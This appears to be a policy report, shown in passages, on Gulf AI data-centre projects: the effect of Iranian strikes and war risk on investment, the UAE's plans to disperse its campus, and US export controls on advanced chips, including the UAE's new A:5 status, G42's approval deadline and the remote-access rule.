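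The second attack came in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran said it had hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain with missiles, and satellite images showed damage to two of them, as Fattah and colleagues report. A spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guard called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". This attack may matter more to investors than the first. After March they could still treat the damage as part of a brief war, but in July Iran targeted the same company's data centres again, so a tenant considering a ten-year lease now has to allow for the risk that a ceasefire will fail.

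### A campus spread out and partly buried

Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt project, originally designed as a single 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. Four of them said it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would continue at its present site with extra protection.

Officials are also considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah in the north and east have mountains. Other measures under discussion include interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

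G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review for security and resilience. This does not really contradict the sources, because work on the first phase can go ahead as planned while officials redraw the rest, and G42 did not deny that they were doing so. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

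Fattah and colleagues cite an estimate that protective features add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre. The estimate comes from Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels and so has an interest in the subject. Protection would add $2 billion to $2.8 billion to the cost of a $40 billion site, or about $1 billion if the percentage applies only to the $16 billion not spent on chips and related equipment. Building underground costs more. Semafor puts the price at over $2,000 per square foot in the United States, so even a million square feet would cost more than $2 billion.

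Dispersal would also make training harder, because the chips that train a leading model constantly exchange results, and linking several sites with fast fibre adds cost and complexity. Inference, which means running finished models for customers, is easy to divide among many smaller sites. A dispersed network would be safer and well suited to serving users in India or Kenya, but less appealing than a single 5-gigawatt campus to a company that wants to train frontier models.

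### Disagreement over the war's effect

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt site in each of their ten countries. They estimated each site's revenue and its costs for construction, chips, power and tax, then discounted these to a single lifetime value. Before they allowed for the war, the UAE came first, 3.5% ahead of the United States. They then tested the effect of two illustrative war scenarios.

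| Scenario | Delay to construction | Extra cost, excluding computing equipment | War insurance each year | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | none | none | none | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of the capital cost | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of the capital cost | 7.8% lower |

A Just Security article co-written by two of the model's developers calls the short-war assumptions relatively conservative, and the insurance rate does look low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that cover in the Gulf rose to 5% of the insured value after the war began, ten times the 0.5% in their short-war case. Even at 0.5%, insurance on a $40 billion site would cost $200 million a year and cancel three-quarters of the supposed saving on power.

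The assumed delay may be too long for Stargate UAE, the project furthest along, whose first phase slipped by only about three months. But that phase was well advanced when the war started, and a developer starting construction now would face disrupted ports, higher prices and nervous foreign engineers from the beginning. The war had also lasted nine months by the end of November, which makes the long scenario harder to dismiss. Neither scenario includes President Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad.

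Soliman, writing in May, argues that the war has left the Gulf's main advantages intact. The region still has energy and nearby users, he says, and its state funds can wait for decades and will not withdraw because a drone gets through. He also points to other places that kept building strategic industries under threat, such as Taiwan (chip factories) and Ukraine (defence-technology companies). He repeated the argument in July in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026).

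Taiwan and Ukraine are only partly comparable to the Gulf. Taiwan built its chip industry under threat of invasion, but it was not being attacked, and its customers have few other suppliers. Ukraine's defence companies are in the same country as their main customer. A company that rents computing capacity can choose a data centre in Texas instead of one in the Gulf.

His strongest evidence is the record of the region's air defences up to 6 May 2026.

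| Weapon | Launched by Iran | Hit something | Did not hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 2,201 | 150 | 93% |
| Drones | 5,208 | 253 | 95% |

Soliman concludes that defending AI data centres is clearly feasible for now, though he expects the advantage to shift between attacker and defender in later years. The figures show that the defences worked well, but even a 95% interception rate leaves a single large target exposed if many drones are aimed at it. If Iran aimed 14 drones at one campus and each had a 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. With 50 drones it would be 92%. This treats each drone as independent and assumes average defences, and a campus with its own interceptors should do better. One hit could stop a good part of a gigawatt campus's computing by damaging the power supply or the cooling, though it would not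 destroy all of it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whose decision matters. Soliman mainly asks whether Gulf governments will keep building, and their conduct so far suggests they will. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ask where a hyperscaler spending its own money would earn the most. A government that wants data centres for strategic reasons can accept a lower return and still attract a tenant by paying the difference.

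The model allows a rough estimate of that difference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value an American site at about $10 billion per 100 megawatts, so a shortfall of 1.7% would be $1.7 billion per gigawatt, and one of 7.8% would be $7.8 billion. Abu Dhabi could easily cover the smaller shortfall for a gigawatt or two. Covering the larger one for the whole five-gigawatt campus would cost $39 billion, nearly as much as building another gigawatt.

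The two sides do disagree about whether tenants will come. Soliman admits that some hyperscalers are waiting, but his industry sources told him projects could pick up quickly once the outlook was clearer. Just Security doubts that hyperscalers will want to add sites in a region where Amazon's servers stayed offline for months. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" if Western companies don't make long-term commitments.

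Khazna says demand has not slowed, and the American companies have not left. Microsoft said its new Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November 2026, and Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028. But Amazon's promise is at most 1% of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, and the first phase in Abu Dhabi has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name. The best evidence for Soliman's view would be a long lease on a large part of the campus's other 4 gigawatts, signed during the war and backed by the tenant's own money.

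## How do US export controls limit what the money can buy?

A Gulf state with the money, a site and a willing tenant can still be unable to get the chips. When Nvidia sells abroad, it has to follow the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but buying from another country doesn't avoid the rules because they also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

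Chinese chips are a risky substitute. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law and lead to fines or prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

### How the rules decide on a shipment

An exporter first checks the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and servers that contain them, are in the most tightly controlled category. A second category covers certain weaker chips.

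Whether a chip needs an export licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups. Group A:5 contains close partners such as Britain, Japan and India. Among the D groups, which mark particular concerns, D:4 is for missile technology and D:5 is for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS requires a licence to export the most advanced chips to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they are also in one of two partner groups, A:5 and A:6. All six Gulf states needed licences when the chip rules reached them in 2023 because BIS had already placed them in D:4 over missile technology.

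The exporter must also find out who owns the buyer. It needs a licence to sell controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that company is located. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig on BIS guidance from May 2026, gives the UAE as one example of where such a company might be. The rule therefore covers sales to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Dubai.

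Another ownership rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

Finally, if an exporter knows or has reason to know that the chips will serve a forbidden purpose, such as Chinese military intelligence, it needs a licence even when the buyer passes every other check. Since November 2026, large-scale renting of computing power to Chinese companies has also required a licence.

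Officials can approve a sale that needs a licence, and they can limit the number of chips or require guards, audits and reports. But an applicant cannot secure approval by offering a higher price, and waiting for a decision is expensive.

### G42 chooses a side

The United States began requiring licences for sales of controlled chips to the Gulf in 2023. Nvidia disclosed in August that American officials had told it to seek licences for some Middle Eastern customers, and in October the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made the requirement general. Officials feared diversion, in which controlled chips, or remote access to them, pass to a user the exporting government meant to exclude, in practice China.

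G42, the UAE's national AI champion, caused concern because it had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. Its investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings by February 2024.

Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, G42 agreed to run its software on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave the American and UAE governments binding security assurances. Unlike the purchases by MGX and QIA, this deal had Abu Dhabi selling part of its own AI company and giving the American buyer a board seat. No Gulf fund is known to have obtained that much influence at OpenAI or Anthropic.

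The bargain brought chips to the UAE, though Microsoft controlled them. Smith disclosed in November 2025 that licences granted under President Biden had let the company build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country. Licences from September 2025 allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft was shipping newer chips that are much faster than an A100, so the actual number of chips was far smaller.

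### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for exports to every country but exempted 18 close allies from most of the requirement. The Gulf states were among roughly 120 countries in a middle tier, each with a default limit of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or around 50,000 H100s. Companies that met strict security standards could apply to exceed that limit.

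Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the day President Trump arrived in Riyadh, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months exporters had to work with a rule that was still in the regulations but that enforcement staff had been told to ignore. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes companies making "risk-based decisions" about how to comply.

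Dropping the Diffusion Rule removed the planned caps on chip sales to the Gulf, but the older license requirement for D:4 countries stayed in force, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. G42 and Humain still needed approval for each shipment. Officials could now approve any number of chips, so the outcome depended more on negotiation.

### The quotas of 2025

The UAE negotiated first, agreeing with the US in May 2025 on a framework for cooperation in AI. Reuters, citing people familiar with a draft, reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. Neither government published those numbers, so the quota was a reported intention that never gave the UAE a legal right to the chips.

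OpenAI's site in Abilene uses about 2 kilowatts of power for each chip, and Humain's latest programme with Nvidia allows for about 3. At those rates, the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would need 1 to 1.5 gigawatts of new capacity every year. G42's share alone would need 200 to 300 megawatts, at least as much as the first phase of Stargate UAE. Construction might therefore well have been a tighter limit than the quota.

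The White House also announced that, under the framework, the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If a gigawatt costs $40 billion, building one in Abu Dhabi commits the UAE to supporting at least $80 billion of construction across the two countries. The UAE doesn't have to pay all of that itself, since helping to finance an American site counts. G42 may also be well ahead of this requirement, since it reportedly has far more capacity in America than at home. But Abu Dhabi cannot use the framework to move computing power out of the United States, because it must add at least as much in America as it adds at home.

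The Commerce Department was slow to issue licences. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that it had approved the first sales under the framework, for American companies' projects in the UAE, but none for G42. On 19 November the department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The GB300 was then Nvidia's newest AI system, and the department was evidently counting its individual processors.

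An allocation of 35,000 chips was about a third of G42's reported share for one year, and about 6% of the 600,000 chips Humain had said it planned to buy. It would fill roughly 70 to 110 megawatts of data center capacity. But it was large by the standard of the Diffusion Rule. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, each GB300 processor has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000, so 35,000 of them come to 2.1 billion. That is more than two and a half times what the rule would have allowed the entire UAE by default over three years.

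The words "up to" in an authorisation mean that it sets a ceiling on what a company may buy. The buyer still has to pay, Nvidia has to have the chips, and somebody has to install them. Deliveries to Humain began within weeks, but those to the Abu Dhabi campus took about six months.

### The UAE's new status

BIS changed the UAE's position far more with a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moved the UAE out of country groups D:4 and D:3 (the group for chemical and biological weapons) and into A:5.

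For most goods this means less paperwork. The UAE's government and certain approved companies can now receive some military items, satellites and equipment for oil production or nuclear power under a standing permission called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year.

BIS was enforcing its license requirement for advanced AI chips only for the D groups, with an exemption for A:5. Moving the UAE from a D group to A:5 would therefore have let almost any company in the country buy these chips freely. To prevent that, BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted a list of approved recipients. As a result, the UAE is in the same group as Britain and Japan but has a chip restriction that they do not.

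| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA for other goods | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | no licence needed | yes | none |
| G42 and its company Core42 | no licence needed | no | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | no licence needed | yes | none |
| MGX | licence needed, with favourable review | no | none |
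| Other companies, including state-owned ones | licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list | only if BIS approves them | none |

The exemption applies only if every final recipient and user of the chips is on the list, so an approved company cannot order them for an unapproved one. Approval of an American company covers all its subsidiaries, but for G42 the list names only G42 itself, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. Khazna, which is building Stargate UAE, is not on it. This need not stop the project, because an approved tenant can own and use the chips in Khazna's buildings, but it affects who may take delivery.

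The list also sets no limit on quantity. The 35,000-chip ceiling of November 2025 was part of a licence, and G42 no longer needs one, so the July rule appears to let it buy as many chips as it can pay for until April. The unpublished framework may still contain a quota, but the two governments would have to enforce it by agreement because exporters cannot find it in the regulations.

BIS's reasons for the change included the UAE's help during the American campaign against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. This is the closest thing on the record to an official statement that Gulf money helped secure chips. It's hard to tell how much the money helped, because BIS also credited the UAE's export controls and role as a trading hub in the same passage.

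Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide and must first consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Ordinary licence applications usually also go to the Defense and Energy departments, so this route is quicker and involves fewer people who might object.

### The deadline of 6 April 2027

The rule guarantees G42 and Core42 less than nine months of access. BIS says that if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval.

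The rule does not define a US company. BIS describes the American firms on the list as "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that G42 might have to move its head office, and perhaps its legal home, to the United States. Under that reading, G42 could still belong largely to Abu Dhabi investors and have Sheikh Tahnoon as its chairman. But BIS could also require American control, and then Abu Dhabi would have to give up control of the company it founded to lead its own AI industry.

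Under a note to the list, the approvals expire automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and the note contains no exception for a company that has met the condition. Covington reads the two passages together to mean that the approvals lapse unless the companies become American. Even so, G42 would be wise to get written notice from BIS, because an exporter checking the list on 7 April would see an expired entry.

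If G42 missed the deadline, it would keep the chips it already has and could apply for renewed approval or for ordinary licences, which would probably be easier to get than they were in 2023. The larger risk is to its planning, because G42 wants to build for years ahead and nobody can be sure what permission it will have next summer. Its American tenants are safer because their approvals have no end date, so a lender might prefer a site filled with Microsoft's chips to one filled with G42's.

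The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the Abu Dhabi fund MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. This is a statement of policy, so BIS could still refuse a particular shipment or take longer than MGX would like. MGX may not need many licences in its own name, because it mainly buys stakes in companies and does not run data centres. The policy would help most in joint projects where MGX owns part of the hardware.

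### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Ata (2026) reported in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE was the first Arab country to gain A:5 status. Saudi Arabia and Qatar were both in D:4 under the 2023 rule, and the July rule did not change their position, so their companies still have to seek licences for advanced chips.

Humain has approval for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, but the November 2025 announcement did not include a Qatari company. The omission matters less while Qatar's Qai is at an early stage. However, Qai's $20 billion plan with Brookfield would take roughly 160,000 to 250,000 chips, which would require several approvals on the scale of Humain's.

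American companies also face stricter export rules for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE. Amazon can send chips to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but it needs one for Riyadh. A hyperscaler comparing two similar sites would have to allow for the chance of a costly licensing delay at the Saudi one.

All three countries made enormous pledges in 2025, yet only the UAE got the new status. Its pledge was the largest, but it had also sold Microsoft a share of G42, dropped Chinese suppliers and supported the United States in the war. Its better treatment is therefore poor evidence that a large pledge is enough. With only three countries and so many differences between them, we can't tell which factor was decisive, or whether Saudi Arabia will get the same terms later.

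### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Until late 2026, the controls had a large gap because a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could often rent one in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Renting a Chinese company remote access to a chip that stayed in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi therefore did not count as an export to China.

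BIS narrowed that gap in May 2025 by warning that chips used to train AI models for Chinese companies might need a licence. But the warning applied only if the seller knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and a company renting chips is unlikely to disclose such a use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, went much further. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips.

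Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the licensing threshold as 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100 or 200 GB300 processors. A Gulf data centre can still rent a few racks to a Chinese customer without a licence, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work and copy data as one system, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. If the UAE spreads its planned campus over several sites and G42 runs them as a single cloud, BIS will probably count Chinese use at all of them together.

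The rule also limits what the UAE gained in July. Being on the approved list does not exempt anyone from BIS's end-use controls, which include the new restriction. G42 and Microsoft can both receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but neither can rent thousands of them to a Chinese AI developer without Washington's permission.

Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future restrictions on buying chips. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social network users, are exempt. The number of Gulf data centres with Chinese customers above the threshold is not public. The reporting has focused on South-East Asia, and AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions sites in Thailand and Malaysia that Chinese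 companies used to train models.

Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there to be high. No Gulf state is on that list, though exports to Saudi Arabia and Qatar already required licences. The rule exempts American companies in the five countries if the exporter files certain reports. It does not appear to exempt them in D:4 countries such as Saudi Arabia, so Amazon may find it easier to send chips to Malaysia than to Saudi Arabia, even though BIS has just marked only Malaysia as a diversion risk.

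The November rule also repealed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had relied on in July to keep requiring licences for unlisted UAE companies, at least for the strongest chips. BIS describes the new restrictions as additions to the current ones, so these companies presumably still need licences, but an exporter would need to check the amended text before relying on July's.

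BIS issued these restrictions as an interim final rule, so they already bind companies, but some may change. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects arguments over the threshold and how BIS counts linked sites, and calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier rentals contestable.

The politics are unsettled too. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. Reuters linked the statement to a dispute over whether the Commerce Department had been too soft on diversion. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that policy was shifting towards tighter controls.

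BIS has warned that it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. BIS granted the UAE's A:5 status through a regulation issued without public consultation, and it could withdraw that status in the same way.

### Controls on models

A state that cannot get enough chips to train a frontier model might try to obtain a finished one, but the Diffusion Rule would have restricted this too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that exporters would have needed permission to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to a broad set of countries. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers do not publish the weights.

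It would also have reached some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. This could soon have affected G42 and Humain. If each of the 35,000 processors in its allocation did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, either company would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. A Gulf developer that kept such a model closed might then have needed American permission to transfer its own weights to another country.

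BIS never enforced this control. The November 2026 rule removed it, along with the separate export category for model weights. That makes it easier for an American developer to put a closed model on servers in the Gulf, which it must do to run the model there for nearby customers. The general controls on military and other forbidden uses still apply, and the repeal doesn't require a developer to give its weights to anyone.

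BIS has long held that foreigners who use software remotely on an American server have not received an export, as long as they cannot download the software or obtain its code. On that reasoning, a ministry in Riyadh can send questions to a model in Texas without an export licence. The November rule narrows BIS's position on remote computing, but its new restriction concerns data centres that serve companies from China and other D:5 countries, not Gulf customers of an American chatbot.

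The chip rules restrict a Gulf state's ability to train and run models on its own machines much more than they restrict its use of American models. A government can buy good AI services without owning a data centre, but if it wants to keep its AI running after Washington or an American company cuts it off, it needs its own chips and US permission to buy them.

### The threatened tax on data centres abroad

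On 20 November 2026, the day after the remote-access rule took effect, President Trump threatened to go much further. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he told a news conference, then said they could but would face "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reported that Trump gave no rate, starting date or list of affected companies. He mentioned a proposed site in Finland but did not single out the Gulf.

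So far Trump has only talked about this, and he said he had not yet told his own officials about the plan. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the Democrats had just won control of Congress. Without Congress, the Commerce Department could still discourage building abroad by delaying licences for Saudi Arabia or removing American companies from the UAE's approved list.

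The threatened tax on building abroad is hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy. In July BIS gave eight American companies licence-free access to chips in the UAE, and the tax would penalise companies for using that access. BIS argued that the access would not compromise data-centre construction in the United States. The 2025 framework addressed the same worry by requiring the UAE to match its own capacity with American capacity.

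The tax's effect on the Gulf would depend on what counts as building. If it fell only on American companies that put up their own data centres, Amazon would pay it on its sites in Saudi Arabia, but OpenAI could rent from G42 and owe nothing, so Gulf landlords might gain business. They would fare far worse if the tax covered any overseas computing capacity that an American company leases, because the campus depends on American tenants.

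G42 may have to become a US company to keep its approval for chips after 6 April 2027. That could expose it to Trump's tax, if the tax ever became law, because it would be a US company building data centres in another country.

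## Do the chip deals strengthen or weaken US control over frontier AI?

Since July 2026 the United States has let the UAE's government, G42 and eight American companies bring advanced AI chips into the UAE without a licence. Supporters believe Washington gains control by tying a rich ally to American technology for decades. Critics believe it has given up its main way to make that ally careful. The two sides partly mean different things by control. Supporters mean influence over which technology a country builds on, while critics mean the legal power to block a particular shipment, customer or copy of a model.

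### The case for the deals

The US government's case for the deals begins with its alliance with the UAE. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS credited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and its commitment to preventing diversion. BIS also said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match investment in its own data centres with investment in American ones. The military tie predates the Trump administration's chip policy, as the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, under President Biden.

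Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, told a technology conference in May 2026, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away" (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*). He compared the UAE's choice of American technology to its departure from OPEC after nearly 60 years, and claimed that American companies could serve about half the world's population from Abu Dhabi.

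Soliman sees Gulf money as an "external accelerator" for American AI. He argues that if the United States supplies the chips, secures the software and shapes the rules, Gulf data centres will spread American standards to the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa. He also warns that China's rival technology is gaining ground through the volume of its chips, and that the Gulf states could still pursue AI with Beijing's help, though by a longer route.

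Refusing to sell the chips would achieve little for Washington if Huawei could fill the order. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. The UAE's reported quota was 500,000 a year. China makes more chips now, but Huawei was not a realistic supplier for a campus of several gigawatts when the United States struck the deal in 2025.

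Supporters also point out that American companies would operate most of the chips. The reported quota gave those companies four-fifths, but the July rule sets no split. They will therefore keep their majority only if they outspend G42 or the two governments enforce the unpublished framework.

The deals also have supporters outside the Trump administration. Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy in the Biden White House, doubted that America could win the AI race without partners who have capital and energy. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes him alongside other supporters. McGurk now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, so he also has a commercial interest.

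### The case against them

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy made the fullest criticism in Just Security soon after the July rule. They fear that Chinese companies will use chips in the Gulf remotely, that hackers will find it easier to steal model weights, and that important infrastructure will be within range of Iranian missiles. They also argue that Washington gave up control over compute, possibly one of its most valuable assets, and asked for very little in return.

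Other researchers are less hostile but describe a harder problem than Al Otaiba does. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, written by four American scholars who visited the country in late 2024 and published by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the UAE as a test case for dealing with ambitious countries that want good relations with both Washington and Beijing. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the present deals back to the Biden administration, which backed Microsoft's partnership with G42 while tightening the export rules. By its account, Biden and Trump agreed about working with the UAE but differed over how many restrictions should come with the chips.

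The UAE's new export status is also unusual. Most other countries in group A:5 belong to the four international groups that coordinate controls on weapons and sensitive technology, but the UAE belongs to none of them. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs write that its designation therefore "sits oddly". Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the status, and that Abu Dhabi had lobbied for it for years.

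### Diversion and G42's Chinese ties

The critics mainly point to risks. None of their three main documents (the Just Security article, a Senate Democratic staff report and an August 2026 letter from House Democrats) cites a case in which AI chips in a Gulf data centre ended up serving a barred Chinese user. The lack of a cited case is weak reassurance, because rented computing leaves no shipping record and smuggling often stays hidden until prosecutors bring charges.

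In January 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The source gave no quantities and did not implicate G42 or any large data-centre operator. BIS acknowledges that illicit buyers could exploit the UAE's ports and trading links, and keeps an export control officer there to watch for them.

Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* makes a more serious allegation about G42 itself. Citing the Financial Times, it says US intelligence officials had caught G42 providing American technology that helped China improve its missiles. But the headline of the cited article refers to "UAE technology". Transferring the UAE's own technology might not have broken American export law, though it would still count against selling G42 the hundreds of thousands of advanced chips it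 wants.

G42's older Chinese connections are better documented. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that American intelligence had warned about the company's links with Huawei and BGI, a Chinese genetics company. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had earlier run a messaging app that American agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. Xiao responded that he had not finished reading the article (Fortune, 2023). The US government also considered putting G42 on its export blacklist.

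G42 responded by changing suppliers, promising to remove Chinese hardware, giving up its Chinese shareholdings and accepting Microsoft's security terms. Critics doubt the break was complete because Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over G42's China fund. The transfer took the Chinese companies off G42's books but kept the money within the same small circle of Abu Dhabi investors. G42's changes may be enough to address concerns about Chinese equipment in its data centres, but they do much less to address concerns about the Emirati leadership's relations with Beijing.

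In July 2024 the UAE cancelled meetings between G42 and congressional staff who wanted to discuss the Microsoft deal, according to Reuters' *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. A spokesperson for the committee involved said the cancellations had added to its worries.

The US also allows some chip sales to China, which complicates the argument. Legis1 reports that a House hearing on 14 July 2026 brought the first official confirmation that Nvidia had begun shipping H200 chips to China. A Chinese company has less reason to smuggle or secretly rent a chip that it can buy. But the newer Blackwell chips, including the GB300s approved for G42, remain off limits to China, so the most advanced Gulf data centres would still be attractive to Chinese companies.

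### Security conditions before and after July 2026

The November 2025 licences came with security and reporting requirements. When approved buyers stopped needing licences, the Commerce Department lost its simplest way of imposing such terms on new shipments.

| Safeguard | Before 10 July 2026 | Since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of sales to G42 | licence required | no licence until 6 April 2027 |
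| Quantity for G42 | up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | no limit in the regulations |
| Security and reporting | licence conditions, plus the 2024 agreement with Microsoft | the Microsoft agreement and voluntary tracking |
| Chinese remote use | licence conditions and general end-use rules | general end-use rules, then a specific licence requirement from 19 November |

Just Security warned in July that the change had removed the limits on Chinese remote access, because those limits were part of the licences. That was true of the July rule, but it no longer describes American policy as a whole. About four months after the July change, the remote-access rule restored a limit on large-scale use and extended it to data centres everywhere.

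A limit on Chinese customers works only if someone can identify them. G42 is piloting a system called the Common Operating Picture to show American partners in real time how its chips are being used. According to the UAE Embassy, the system uses cryptography to track every workload and verify that its user is authorised. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that the system could give American officials "total transparency" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

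The system could make cheating much harder, but it is voluntary, and someone still has to investigate who owns the customers. Tracking may show that a computing job belongs to an approved account without revealing that a Chinese company owns the customer through a firm in Dubai. The Senate Democrats object that the arrangement allows G42 to write the standards others will use to judge it. American officials could meet much of that objection by publishing the technical rules and letting an independent auditor test them.

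Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud company Core42, dismissed some of the criticism of the July rule as "inaccurate". *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports his argument that the new status will strengthen security. A sensible version of this argument is that a company with valuable privileges has a lot to lose if investigators catch it breaking the rules. G42's privileges also expire in April unless BIS renews them.

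That argument depends on violators facing a real chance of being caught. In testimony to the House in July, Kessler (2026) said that BIS had raised its total penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The large cases he listed included settlements with the equipment maker Applied Materials and the software company Cadence. These penalties show that BIS is willing to punish large companies, but they are little evidence of how well it can monitor computing in Abu Dhabi. According to Legis1, Kessler told the same hearing that his enforcement unit was overburdened and asked for a $215 million budget increase.

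### Model weights in the Gulf

A stolen model is easier to move than diverted chips, and the theft can be harder to detect. A shipment of 35,000 processors fills many trucks, and an inspector can count the machines afterwards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, leaving the original in place.

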